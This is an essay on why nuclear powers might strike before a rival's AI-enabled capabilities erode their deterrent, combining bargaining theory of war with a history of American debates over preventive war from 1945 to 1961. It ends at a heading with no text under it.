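# Nuclear Powers' Incentives to Strike Before a Rival's Defences Mature, and How AI Could Shift Strategic Stability

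## The argument for acting early and the ideas it rests on

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union based their security on it during the Cold War, and all nine states that have nuclear weapons today rely on some form of it. If a rival could find and destroy a state's nuclear weapons, or shoot down whatever survived, the threat would lose its force. A state that expects this can try to repair its deterrent, accept a weaker position, or act against the rival while its deterrent still works.

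Strategists have argued over that last course since 1945. Several writers have recently raised it again because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches skilled humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, which far exceeds humans at nearly all of them.

### First strikes, second strikes and stability

A first strike is a nuclear attack that opens a nuclear war, usually aimed at the other side's nuclear forces. A second strike is retaliation with the weapons that survive, and the prospect of it deters a first strike. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes how the United States protects its ability to retaliate by dividing its arsenal among land-based missiles, bombers and submarines, which can stay hidden hundreds of feet down in the ocean. To prevent retaliation, an attacker would have to disable all of these forces at once.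 Mutual assured destruction is the condition in which two states can each destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

Counterforce attacks target an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. A disarming strike is a counterforce attack meant to leave the enemy unable to retaliate, and it has to be almost perfect. A strike that destroyed 95 percent of a 300-warhead arsenal would leave 15 warheads, enough to hit 15 cities. A state that doubts whether its weapons would survive can adopt launch on warning, which means launching a retaliatory strike when sensors report an attack, before the warheads arrive. This saves the missiles, but leaders have only minutes to decide, on evidence that may be wrong.

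Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear power has a strong incentive to strike first or engage in an arms race. First-strike stability, the part that concerns crises, depends on how much a leader would gain by striking first rather than waiting.

A state attacks pre-emptively when it believes its enemy is about to strike and war has practically started. A preventive attack is one a state makes when no enemy attack is imminent but it expects the balance of power to shift against it later. It chooses war, or the risk of one, over a future that might have stayed peaceful on bad terms.

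### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case for acting early runs as follows.

1. The state's deterrent works now. A rival that attacked it would suffer retaliation it could not bear.
2. A rival's AI will cancel that deterrent, and soon enough to matter to leaders now in office.
3. The rival would then be able to dominate the state.
4. The rival cannot credibly promise to hold back once it has that power.
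5. Some action open to the state now is better, by its own reckoning, than waiting.

If all five hold, the state is in a closing window, a period in which it can still act with an advantage or a deterrent that it expects to lose.

The second premise covers several technical possibilities. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) mentions AI-based intelligence that locates warheads and submarines, and autonomous weapons that knock out command systems very quickly. Others worry about a missile defence that lets nothing through. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would make a reliable disarming strike possible. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that decision-makers' beliefs about the technology determine how they behave, and that the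 fear that a rival is close to a disarming capability could motivate preventive action even if the capability is a fantasy.

The third premise is usually discussed as "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all others, including nuclear powers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question how easily a state could gain one. They picture AI progress as a series of capability levels, in which a state at level 30 might overpower a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. A long lead would be hard to keep if, as they claim, AI companies cannot stop a well-resourced state from stealing their models. Goldstein and Salib add an outcome between parity and domination, in which a state with AGI might win every proxy war while its rivals' nuclear weapons still protected their own territory. Those rivals would lose influence abroad but keep their independence,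 so they would have much less reason to risk a nuclear war than if they faced domination.

The fifth premise leaves the action unspecified. A cyberattack on a data centre, a conventional strike on a chip factory and a nuclear attack on missile silos are all ways of acting early, and an argument that supports the first may weigh against the last.

### How strongly writers state it

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage makes the argument most bluntly, in a paper commissioned for the 2025 collection by the research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. He expects competition over AI to make several kinds of crisis likely, including a war to stop a rival from achieving or deploying an intolerable capability. If a state believed that a rival was close to AI that could instantly neutralise the state's nuclear deterrent, he writes, the perceived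 imperative to strike first "could become overwhelming", even on incomplete information. He calls this "preemptive war", but it would be preventive, because the attacker in his account is responding to a future capability rather than an imminent attack.

Brundage's main reason is that AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, whereas the Cold War powers had a long time to work out ideas such as mutual assured destruction and to build up diplomatic and military contacts. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Such speed makes the second premise more frightening, but a government with a few weeks' notice would also have little time to learn what its rival has or to prepare an attack that would work. Brundage describes what leaders might feel driven to do, but he puts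 no probability on it and does not discuss in that passage what retaliation the attacker would suffer.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among five catastrophic risks of an AI race. They claim that nations have an incentive to fight if they believe that AGI confers a decisive strategic advantage, and that the danger is greatest if their adversaries will not, or cannot, commit in advance to not using it for domination. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that states have fought preventive wars in the past but give "reasons for doubt" that they would do so in an AI race. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might fail to eliminate the rival's programme. The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, also both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard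 to imagine either going to war with the other over an activity that looks harmless.

Rendall and colleagues argue that a state might still risk nuclear war rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage, as they say the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They think this would be most likely if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, a cycle in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems. The Cuban precedent is narrower than it may seem, because President Kennedy risked nuclear war by choosing a naval blockade of Cuba but took care not to start one.

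Goldstein and Salib give the least support to the argument for an early attack by the threatened state. They are unsure whether AGI would break deterrence at all, because nuclear weapons are a primitive technology that engineers understood in the 1950s, the weapons are not on any network, and physics limits how far a submarine's noise carries through churning seawater. If AGI did seem about to break deterrence, they expect states to adopt "high-risk strategies" to preserve the second strike: giving more officials authority to launch, or building "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps cancelling the launch. These measures raise the danger of an accidental or rogue launch, but a state that trusts them to preserve its deterrent has less reason to attack.

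### Why a promise of restraint may not help

The fourth premise has the most developed theory behind it. War destroys lives and wealth, so two states that agree about their relative strength should be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a rising state cannot credibly promise not to exploit its future strength.

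In his model, two states, A and B, divide something worth 1 in every period, such as the income from a territory. In each period, A demands a share, and B either accepts or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps everything from then on. A wins with probability p₁ if war comes now and with a higher probability p₂ if it comes in any later period. B's cost of war is c_B. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is closer to 1 the more the states care about the future.

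Fearon reasons backwards from the second period. A is by then stronger and will demand p₂ + c_B(1 − δ), the largest share B would rather concede than fight over. B can see this coming. The most that A can offer B now, to keep it from attacking, is the whole prize for one period. Even that is too little whenever

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)²

The left side is roughly B's expected loss of power, and the right side reflects B's cost of fighting. Suppose A's chance of winning will jump from 0.3 to 0.8, δ is 0.9 and war costs B one period's income. War now is worth 6 to B. The best available peace is worth 1.9, with B getting all the income in the first period and a tenth of it in every later period. Both sides would do better with a permanent split that gave B 65 percent. It would be worth 6.5 to B and 3.5 to A, while war now would give A less than 3. B turns it down because nothing would hold A to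 it after the first period.

No state in this model is mistaken or greedy for conquest. Fearon argues that the declining state attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it does not expect to be attacked. His example is 1914, when German leaders watched Russian military power grow. Russia might have wished to promise moderation in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have gained by pushing harder, whatever it had promised. Fearon adds that German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so the preventive motive made them more willing to risk war but probably did not cause it alone.

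B has a commitment problem too. If B could commit to fighting in the second period rather than giving in, A would win no concessions by growing stronger, and B would have no reason to attack in the first period. A nuclear "dead hand" is an attempt to make that commitment, but it works only if the rival's technology cannot disable it first.

Powell (2006) showed that Fearon's case belongs to a wider family. Let 1 be the actor growing stronger and 2 its adversary. Let M₁(t) and M₂(t) be what each can secure by force at time t, and let B now stand for the total value of everything there is to divide. Bargaining breaks down when

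δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

The left side is the shift in power from one period to the next, and the right side is the surplus that peace preserves, which is the part of the total that fighting would destroy. War comes when the shift in power is larger than this surplus. Pre-emption works by the same mechanism. A leader who keeps negotiating in a crisis gives the rival the chance to strike first, and if striking first is a large advantage, giving up that chance means a sudden loss of power.

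For preventive war between very patient states Powell's condition becomes simpler:

Δ(1 − d) > d

Here Δ is the rise in the rising state's chance of winning and d is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. Since a probability can rise by at most 1, the formula implies that preventive war is never rational in this model if war would destroy half or more of the prize, however fast power is shifting. Fearon's own condition obscures this limit because he counts the damage from war as a one-time loss, which a patient state can weigh against benefits that continue indefinitely. Powell makes this criticism of a related model of Fearon's. Powell's version is the better guide to nuclear war, since cities and industries would not be there to divide afterwards.

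Outsiders ordinarily soften the commitment problem, because a state that breaks a treaty loses trade and allies. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong that applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence, argues that this check would fail because, by definition, nobody could punish a state with a decisive strategic advantage for breaking its word. The post puts the chance that a country which developed superintelligence alone would gain such an advantage at over 50 percent, a figure based on personal judgement rather than calculation. By the post's reasoning, a state could tolerate or even welcome a rival's superintelligence if the rival could guarantee that it would share the gains.

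*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could commit itself not to "trample" adversaries with advanced AI, concedes that a credible promise would be hard to make to a rival already certain it would be dominated. A rival that was only worried might need much less reassurance, just enough to keep its fear below the level at which it would start a war.

### Two closing windows

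Either the stronger or the weaker state can have a motive to strike preventively, but the two cases have little in common beyond a sense that time is short.

In one, a leader is about to lose its superiority. The United States was in this position before the Soviet Union acquired a large nuclear force. In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower wondered whether the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might oblige his country to start a war "at the most propitious moment". The early attack that Goldstein and Salib mention is another example. A country that already has AGI may be tempted to attack because it could conquer its rivals before they have AGI too.

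In the other case, a weaker state is about to lose its deterrent, as in the five premises and Brundage's warning. The state has no superiority to exploit, but its threat will still work for a while.

What separates them is the retaliation each would face. A leader may be able to destroy a rival's small or primitive arsenal before it is used. The weaker state faces an opponent whose forces are intact and probably better than its own. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a preprint on the race to AGI, gives a formula that shows how much this matters. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worth launching only if the attacker values victory at more than

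V* = [I + (1 − π)D] / π

where π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from nuclear war and I is the fixed cost of acting. Set D at 100 and ignore I. At a 90 percent chance of success, the attacker need value victory at only about 11. At 10 percent the figure is 900. As π falls towards zero, which is what a secure second strike means, no prize is large enough.

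The preprint contrasts this with the AGI race, in which it assumes that the first state to control AGI completely dominates all others, so waiting no longer keeps a state safe. The contrast depends on that assumption, because if the lagging state's submarines could still retaliate after the leader had AGI, waiting would protect the lagging state much as it did in the Cold War.

Both windows can be open at once. The state that leads in AI may see its lead shrinking, while the state behind it fears that its missiles will no longer deter an attack. Each then has a reason to suspect the other of planning to act first.

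### Waiting, striking and the options in between

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows which option would tempt a weaker nuclear state. The state rates the harm of its own destruction at 100 and the harm of domination by its rival at 80. It believes it faces a 30 percent chance of domination if it waits. The rival can retaliate against a nuclear attack. The state also has a limited option, such as sabotage or a conventional strike on the rival's AI facilities. This option carries a harm of 5 in itself and cuts the chance of domination to 10 percent, but it may escalate to nuclear war.

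| Option | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 30% × 80 | 24 |
| All-out nuclear strike | near-certain destruction in return | about 100 |
| Limited attack, 10% risk of escalation | 5 + 10% × 100 + 10% × 80 | 23 |
| Limited attack, 20% risk of escalation | 5 + 20% × 100 + 10% × 80 | 33 |

The all-out strike is by far the worst choice. It would be worse than waiting even if domination were certain, because the loss from waiting would then be 80. Assured retaliation therefore deters an all-out strike, but it does not make the state content to wait. A limited attack is better than waiting by one point when the risk of escalation is 10 percent, equal to it at 11 percent, and much worse at 20 percent.

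No government can estimate such a risk to within a few percentage points, yet in this example a difference that small can determine whether attacking is better than waiting. The more the state fears domination, the more escalation risk it will accept. If it puts the chance of domination at 60 percent, and the limited attack still removes two thirds of that danger, attacking remains the better choice up to an escalation risk of 27 percent. If reassurance lowers the estimated chance of domination from 30 percent to 25, and the attack again removes two thirds of it, waiting has an expected loss of 20, against about 22 for an attack with a 10 percent risk of escalation. This is why the uncertain rival in *Demonstrating Restraint* is easier to hold back than the certain one. It is also why proposals for early action against AI projects, such as the regime of mutual sabotage that its supporters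 call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), concentrate on measures short of nuclear war.

The ranking of the all-out strike depends on the state's leaders valuing their country's survival more than their own rule, and some may not. Powell models a government made up of two factions and finds that the one in power may choose war even when a settlement would leave the nation richer, if war improves its chances of staying in office. This is more likely when the country will probably win and when war destroys little, and a nuclear war against a rival with a second-strike capability meets neither condition. For the result to apply to such a war, the leaders would have to expect to survive in their bunkers, or regard the end of the regime as worse than the end of the country. If such leaders value domination at 150 instead of 80, the all-out strike becomes better than waiting once the chance of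 domination passes two thirds. A limited attack with a modest risk of escalation would still be better than either, so the leaders would also have to believe that nothing short of a full strike could work.

A belief that war is coming anyway is more dangerous, because it can lead even leaders with ordinary values to strike. They no longer expect a 70 percent chance of carrying on as before if they wait. Suppose that striking first would reduce the damage to their state from 100 to 90 by destroying some of the rival's weapons before they were used. In peacetime that is no reason to attack. But if leaders put the chance of nuclear war at about 87 percent or more, they expect less damage from striking than from waiting, and their motive changes from preventive to pre-emptive.

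Thomas Schelling, the economist and strategist, described how two sides might persuade themselves to strike first, each fearing a surprise attack because it knows that the other fears one. Fearon notes that Powell disputed whether rational adversaries could fall into such a spiral. According to Fearon, leaders in July 1914 worried about the military advantage of moving first only late in the crisis, and until the end they weighed it against the political damage of appearing to be the aggressor. Rendall and colleagues think that fears of an AI-enabled first strike, justified or not, could make states quick to attack in a crisis. They add that the crisis could start over something else, such as Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

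## The American nuclear lead, 1945 to 1961

For four years after it destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its leaders expected the Soviet Union to build a bomb eventually, and some Americans wondered whether to go to war before it did. The question remained after the monopoly ended, because the United States stayed far ahead for more than another decade. As late as September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, a White House official worked out how 55 bombers might hit the Soviet long-range force while it was still on the ground.

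The United States let its nuclear superiority shrink in these years, although the bargaining models of Fearon and Powell imply that the risk of preventive war should have been high. Soviet power was about to rise steeply, nothing could have held Stalin to a promise once it had risen, and at first his bombers could hardly reach American cities.

### What the lead amounted to

American officers drew up early plans for an atomic air offensive against the Soviet Union without knowing how many bombs they had. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*, they assumed a large supply when the stockpile held nine. They also thought they might lose up to 35 percent of the attacking B-29 bombers.

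The table gives the two arsenals at the end of each year, as Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen compiled them for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2010. The American figures are official ones that the government later made public, while the Soviet figures are estimates.

| Year | American warheads | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
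| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |
| 1954 | 1,703 | 150 |
| 1961 | about 22,000 | about 2,500 |

In May 1949 a committee of officers reported to the US Joint Chiefs of Staff on what an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would achieve. According to Gentile's *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (2000), this Harmon Report found that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry but would not break the Soviet will to fight, and might even strengthen it. The committee still thought an atomic attack was the only way to do serious damage quickly. In August the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, sooner than most American forecasters had expected. The American monopoly therefore ended before the United States had an arsenal that its own officers believed could win a war.

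After 1949 the gap in numbers kept widening, to more than 1,500 warheads by 1954, yet American officials felt they were losing their advantage because they worried about how many bombs the Soviet Union could land on the United States. *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security*, a secret National Security Council review of April 1950 better known as NSC 68, assumed that 40 to 60 percent of the Soviet bombs sent would reach their targets. A stockpile of 200 would then put about 100 on the United States, which NSC 68 judged would seriously damage the country. It therefore called the day the Soviet Union had 200 bombs a "critical date" and expected it in 1954. Later estimates suggest that the Soviet Union reached that number about a year later.

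### Russell's threat and von Neumann's remark

The best-known civilian to argue for using the monopoly was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. Russell wanted a world government strong enough to prevent wars, and he saw the Soviet Union as the main obstacle. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. Russell thought the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept the plan.

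People still dispute what Bertrand Russell said at Westminster School in London in November 1948. The philosopher David Blitz examines the printed text in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* Answering a question after his talk, Russell set out three alternatives "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in". The West could fight before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs and win fairly swiftly, fight afterwards and win amid frightful destruction, or submit. Russell called submission unthinkable and said the choice between the other two seemed clear, to him at least.

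*Reynolds News* reported that Russell had said the West must either fight before Russia had the bomb or "lie down and let them govern us". Russell denied saying this, and the sentence is not in the printed text of the talk. Nigel Lawson, a future chancellor of the exchequer, heard the talk as a schoolboy and decades later described it as a plain call for a nuclear attack. Nicholas Griffin, who edited Russell's letters, objected that Lawson had left out the condition Russell attached. Lawson replied that the condition made no difference because Russell had expected the Russians to persist.

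Blitz agrees with Griffin, arguing that urging a threat that might avert a war is different from urging the war. Russell's other writing from 1948 makes this defence harder. In "The Outlook for Mankind" he ranked a lasting division of the world as the best outcome and "a war soon, ending in an American victory" as the next best. He doubted that anyone could convince the Russians they would lose, and he wrote that he expected a war. In a 1959 television interview, quoted in Ray Perkins's *Russell and Preventive War*, Russell said he had been ready to fight if the Soviet Union refused, because "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". He therefore came close to advocating war, since he meant the threat and expected the Soviet Union to reject it.

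Russell did leave the Soviet Union a way out through international control of the bomb. If it had worked, international control would have dealt with the commitment problem directly, since neither side could have exploited a bomb it did not own. Russell thought the world was unlikely to stay divided between the two blocs for long, but the division lasted four decades.

John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory and advised the American weapons programme, attached no conditions. "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" he supposedly remarked, then asked why wait until five o'clock when one o'clock would do. Blitz traces the quotation through two later books to an article by Clay Blair in *Life* magazine in February 1957. Von Neumann had died that month, so he could not correct Blair's account of remarks he had reportedly made seven years earlier, in 1950.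 The wording may have been polished in retelling. Even if it is exact, the quotation does not show which targets he would have bombed or what he thought the Soviet army would do next.

### The argument inside the government

Officers who favoured attacking first faced a strong American belief that the country does not start wars. Several proposed redefining what counted as starting one. General Orvil Anderson, the main author of the official survey of the bombing of Japan, wrote in it that an enemy commits an act of war when it builds a force intended for America's eventual destruction. Under that definition, destroying the force before it was used would count as defence.

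The board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini reached a similar conclusion. According to Gentile, it wanted the country to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression" so that the armed forces could strike before an enemy did significant damage. The Joint Chiefs sent the report to President Truman with the paragraphs on this proposal bracketed for his attention. They told him that the decision was political and his to make, and did nothing to discredit the idea. The defence secretary, James Forrestal, explained in a covering letter that the bracketed passages concerned a proposed law redefining aggression. The law would have required the president, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an atomic attack.

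Gentile reads this as a move towards preventive war. He defines that as striking an enemy that appears to threaten an air attack, which is broad enough to include pre-emption, and some of the passages he quotes fit pre-emption better. But Anderson's formula treated the building of a force as an attack, so it would have justified a strike years before any Soviet bomber was ready. That removes the distinction between preventive war and pre-emption.

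The argument for preventive war became public in August 1950, when the secretary of the navy, Francis Matthews, told an audience at the Boston Navy Yard that the United States should declare itself willing to do anything for peace, even "instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The administration disowned the speech, but Matthews kept his post for almost another year and then became ambassador to Ireland.

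Anderson, by then commandant of the Air War College, fared worse. He told a reporter that, given the order, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week" (History News Network, *Quote of the Day*, 2006). He added that he thought he could explain to Christ that he had saved civilisation. His count of the nests is doubtful, because American intelligence had just misjudged the date of the first Soviet test. The air force chief, General Hoyt Vandenberg, removed him from his command for openly challenging the official policy of containing the Soviet Union, and Anderson retired at the end of the year. The strategist Bernard Brodie wrote to him that the affair had put his view to the nation more forcefully than anything else could have.

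### The rejection in NSC 68

When Matthews spoke, the government had already considered preventive war and rejected it in secret. *America's Cold Warrior* recounts that Truman ordered a review of American strategy after the Soviet test, and that a team under Paul Nitze of the State Department wrote it between February and April 1950. Their paper, NSC 68, compares four courses: carrying on as before, withdrawing to the Western Hemisphere, going to war, and building up American and allied strength much faster.

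NSC 68, drafted by Nitze's team, took the argument for war seriously. Supporters of war claimed that the Soviet Union was already at war with the free world and held back its armies only because that suited it. Some added that democracies would never mobilise fully except in a war, which NSC 68 conceded was "a powerful argument in the light of history".

NSC-68 first argues that the United States could mount no effective offensive except an atomic one. Bombs alone would probably not make the Kremlin surrender, and the Soviet army would still be able to dominate most or all of Eurasia. A long war would follow, destroying the free institutions of Western Europe, which the United States most wanted to protect.

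The drafters also expected many Americans to find a surprise attack repugnant, and thought the shock of responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Still more people in Western Europe would doubt that the war was just, particularly after living through a Soviet occupation. Victory would hardly make it easier to build a stable international order. The drafters concluded that these considerations ruled out an attack.

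NSC 68 ruled out preventive war but left pre-emption open, allowing a counter-attack against a Soviet blow that was already on its way or about to fall. It argued that modern weapons gave a growing advantage to whoever struck first, so the United States should be ready to strike, if possible, before the Soviet blow landed.

The drafters also rejected Russell's proposed use of the bomb, noting that the United States was not prepared to threaten to use its atomic superiority to force the Soviet Union into an agreement. They recommended the build-up instead, arguing that it would postpone the dangerous date of 1954. The build-up made waiting less dangerous, which removed the fifth premise of the case for early war, that acting now is better than waiting.

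The temptation to strike might have returned if the United States had retreated to its own hemisphere and watched the Soviet Union take over Eurasia. The drafters thought it possible that many Americans would then come to favour a surprise attack, "in a desperate attempt to alter decisively the balance of power". They thought the Soviet Union would probably foresee this and attack first.

### Eisenhower's doubts

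The Korean War began in June 1950, and Truman used it to carry out the build-up. By the time Dwight Eisenhower became president in January 1953, the United States had more than 800 bombs, so the objection that it had too few no longer held. It had also tested a hydrogen device, the first step towards weapons hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear weapon of its own.

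In his letter that September to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about "the most propitious moment" for war, Eisenhower worried as much about money and liberty as about bombs. He feared that a country that had to stay armed against surprise attack indefinitely might exhaust its economy or slide into dictatorship, and he treated the choice of whether to start a war as a matter of duty to future generations.

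The historian Marc Trachtenberg shows in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1989) that this thinking persisted. In the spring of 1954, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately bringing on a war before Soviet thermonuclear weapons became a real menace. The army chief of staff, General Matthew Ridgway, called the idea contrary to every principle on which the nation rested. That June, Eisenhower asked the National Security Council whether the country should get ready to fight the Soviet Union. He told the council that he had raised the question before and had always been serious about it.

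Eisenhower repeatedly objected to preventive war because of the destruction it would cause. In 1954 he told senior officers that victory would leave them a ruined area from the Elbe to Vladivostok, without government or communications, and asked what they would do with it. At a press conference that August, he called preventive war an impossibility, because a war that left several cities in ruins would have prevented nothing. By the end of the year, official national security policy required the United States and its allies to reject preventive war and any act intended to provoke war.

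In October 1953, Eisenhower's administration decided to rely on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation and to spend less on conventional forces. This made deterrence cheaper and eased his fear that maintaining it permanently would bankrupt the country. Like Nitze's team, he left room for pre-emption, intending to strike first if he had clear evidence that a Soviet attack was coming. By 1957, according to The American Prospect (1994), the armed forces were preparing plans to do so.

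### Why no attack came

The shortage of bombs explains much of why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union up to 1949. The Harmon Report described an offensive larger than the United States could have mounted for most of its nuclear monopoly, and even that would not have won the war. The shortage quickly becomes a weaker explanation after 1950 and explains almost nothing by 1953.

Soviet power in Europe explains American restraint for more of the period. It comes first among the reasons in NSC 68 and still applied under Eisenhower, because the Soviet army could invade Western Europe even if Soviet cities were destroyed. Until the Soviet Union could bomb the United States in strength, it held Western Europe hostage. It had no second strike against the American homeland, but it could still destroy something American leaders valued nearly as much.

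By contrast, *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a study in the Pentagon's files, lists several possible reasons why the United States never exploited its monopoly and judges that the most important was "probably the strong moral aversion in the United States to initiating war". NSC 68 supports this in part, since Nitze's team treated the moral objections as important in themselves. Truman took the same view in his memoirs, writing that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace". Gentile warns against relying on the memoirs, because ideas about deterrence that took hold only after 1950 shaped how Truman looked back.

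Moral feeling could favour an attack as well as oppose it. Anderson expected to justify himself before Christ, and Eisenhower framed his question as one of duty to future generations. Moral objections did not stop officers from proposing an attack, but they raised the standard of proof, which no advocate could meet while the military case was so poor. Nitze's team never had to decide about a war that looked both easy to win and wrong. As an explanation for American restraint, the Soviet threat to Europe has the firmest support in the documents, with moral objection close behind. Uncertainty about whether Soviet nuclear weapons would survive an attack hardly mattered until the Soviet Union had some.

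Historians disagree about how near the United States came to preventive war. *Historical Trends on Preemption* contends that its advocates "never got a serious hearing". Gentile finds that the idea influenced military thinking but never became policy. Trachtenberg goes furthest, arguing that concern about the shifting balance shaped American strategy at the highest level until 1954. In his account, it made the United States cautious in Korea while it was militarily weak and bolder once its build-up had taken effect. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues more generally that neither theories nor histories have fully explained American leaders' decisions about nuclear weapons.

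Preventive war appears to have had a serious hearing. Truman's administration examined it in writing and rejected it, and Eisenhower raised it with the National Security Council more than once. But neither president is known to have ordered preparations for a preventive attack. Trachtenberg has strong evidence of what leaders discussed, but his claim about Korea relies on an inference from timing. The build-up could have made American leaders bolder even if they weren't thinking about preventive war.

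### Berlin and the missile gap

West Berlin lay deep inside communist East Germany, with a few thousand Western troops to defend it. In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told President Kennedy that the West must agree by December to a German peace treaty that would make the city neutral. In August the East Germans began to build the Berlin Wall. American plans called for larger and larger ground operations to keep the routes to the city open. If those failed, the next step was the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP-62, the only plan for general nuclear war.

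Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can reach another continent in about half an hour. Photographs from the new Corona reconnaissance satellites helped disprove it. A national intelligence estimate of September 1961 put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The United States was far ahead. The economist Carl Kaysen, who worked on Kennedy's National Security Council staff, recalled in a 1986 interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the missile gap turned out to have "the other sign".

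This revived the possibility of destroying the Soviet arsenal in a first strike, which had seemed out of reach for years. In 1950, NSC 68 had warned of a future Soviet stockpile of 200 bombs. By 1961 the Soviet Union had many more warheads than that, but the forces that could carry them to America were based at a few unprotected airfields and missile pads. Even an arsenal that has grown tenfold can be easy to destroy if its owner is slow to protect it.

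### Kaysen's raid

Kaysen disliked SIOP-62 because it was enormous and slow. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), he told General Maxwell Taylor, the president's military adviser, that the full force of about 2,300 aircraft and missiles would kill 54 percent of the Soviet population in the first 72 hours alone. The plan also struck China and Eastern Europe, whether or not they had entered the war. Officials at the time expected it to kill some 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). So large an attack would give the Soviet Union warning, and Kaysen considered retaliation inevitable. He asked whether the attack would be an appropriate response if the Soviet army drove back three Western divisions on the East German border.

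His alternative was a surprise attack on the long-range forces alone. American missiles were too few and too unreliable, so he turned to bombers, and the arithmetic ran like this:

1. He counted 88 aim points: 46 home bases for bombers, 26 staging bases from which they could fly on to the United States, and 16 aim points at ICBM sites.
2. The staging bases could wait for an hour, which left 62 for the first wave.
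3. About a third of these, 21, lay close enough to another target for one aircraft to bomb both, so 41 bombers would be enough.
4. If a quarter of the force failed to arrive, the United States would have to send 55.

The bombers would cross the Soviet frontier at many points, flying too low for the air defences to detect or stop them. All the bombs would fall within 15 minutes. Kaysen thought the first wave might kill fewer than a million people, and probably not many more than 500,000.

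Kaysen did not expect the strike to destroy all Soviet nuclear forces. There might be more missile sites than he knew of, the bombers might have dispersed or taken off, and missile submarines might be at sea. He therefore wanted to keep much of the American force in reserve and tell Khrushchev that the United States would spare Soviet cities as long as the Soviet Union spared American ones, and that it would offer reasonable terms. Kaysen admitted that he could only speculate about whether Khrushchev would respond to such an offer in time.

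An American first strike that missed part of the Soviet force would have left the United States open to terrible losses. Kaysen put that force at between 1,000 and 2,000 megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT), so a raid that destroyed nine tenths of it could leave 100 megatons or more. He charted what would happen if all, half or a tenth of the force got through. "In thermonuclear warfare, people are easy to kill," he wrote, and even a few megatons aimed at cities could kill between 5 and 13 million Americans, because so many of them lived in New York and Chicago.

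Timing was another weakness. On 27 September the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, General Lyman Lemnitzer, told Kennedy that Soviet crews on routine standby would need up to three hours to launch their missiles, but crews on alert with their missiles fuelled would need only 5 to 10 minutes (Burr, 2001, *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*). Kaysen's 15 minutes would have been short enough against crews on routine standby. But he had designed the raid for use after a lost battle in Germany, when Soviet crews would almost certainly have been on alert.

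Kaysen wanted an option for a president who was already losing a conventional war and whose only other plan was SIOP-62. The raid would have been a first strike, but its purpose was to escalate that war. The prospect of losing the American nuclear lead played no part in his reasoning.

In the memorandum, Kaysen also described a danger that could arise without a decision to go to war. If a false alarm sent the bombers off and Washington then recalled them, they would need about eight hours on the ground before they could fly again. During that time the United States would be weaker than before the alarm. Kaysen feared that commanders would know this and refuse to believe the alarm was false.

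### What Kennedy and his advisers did with it

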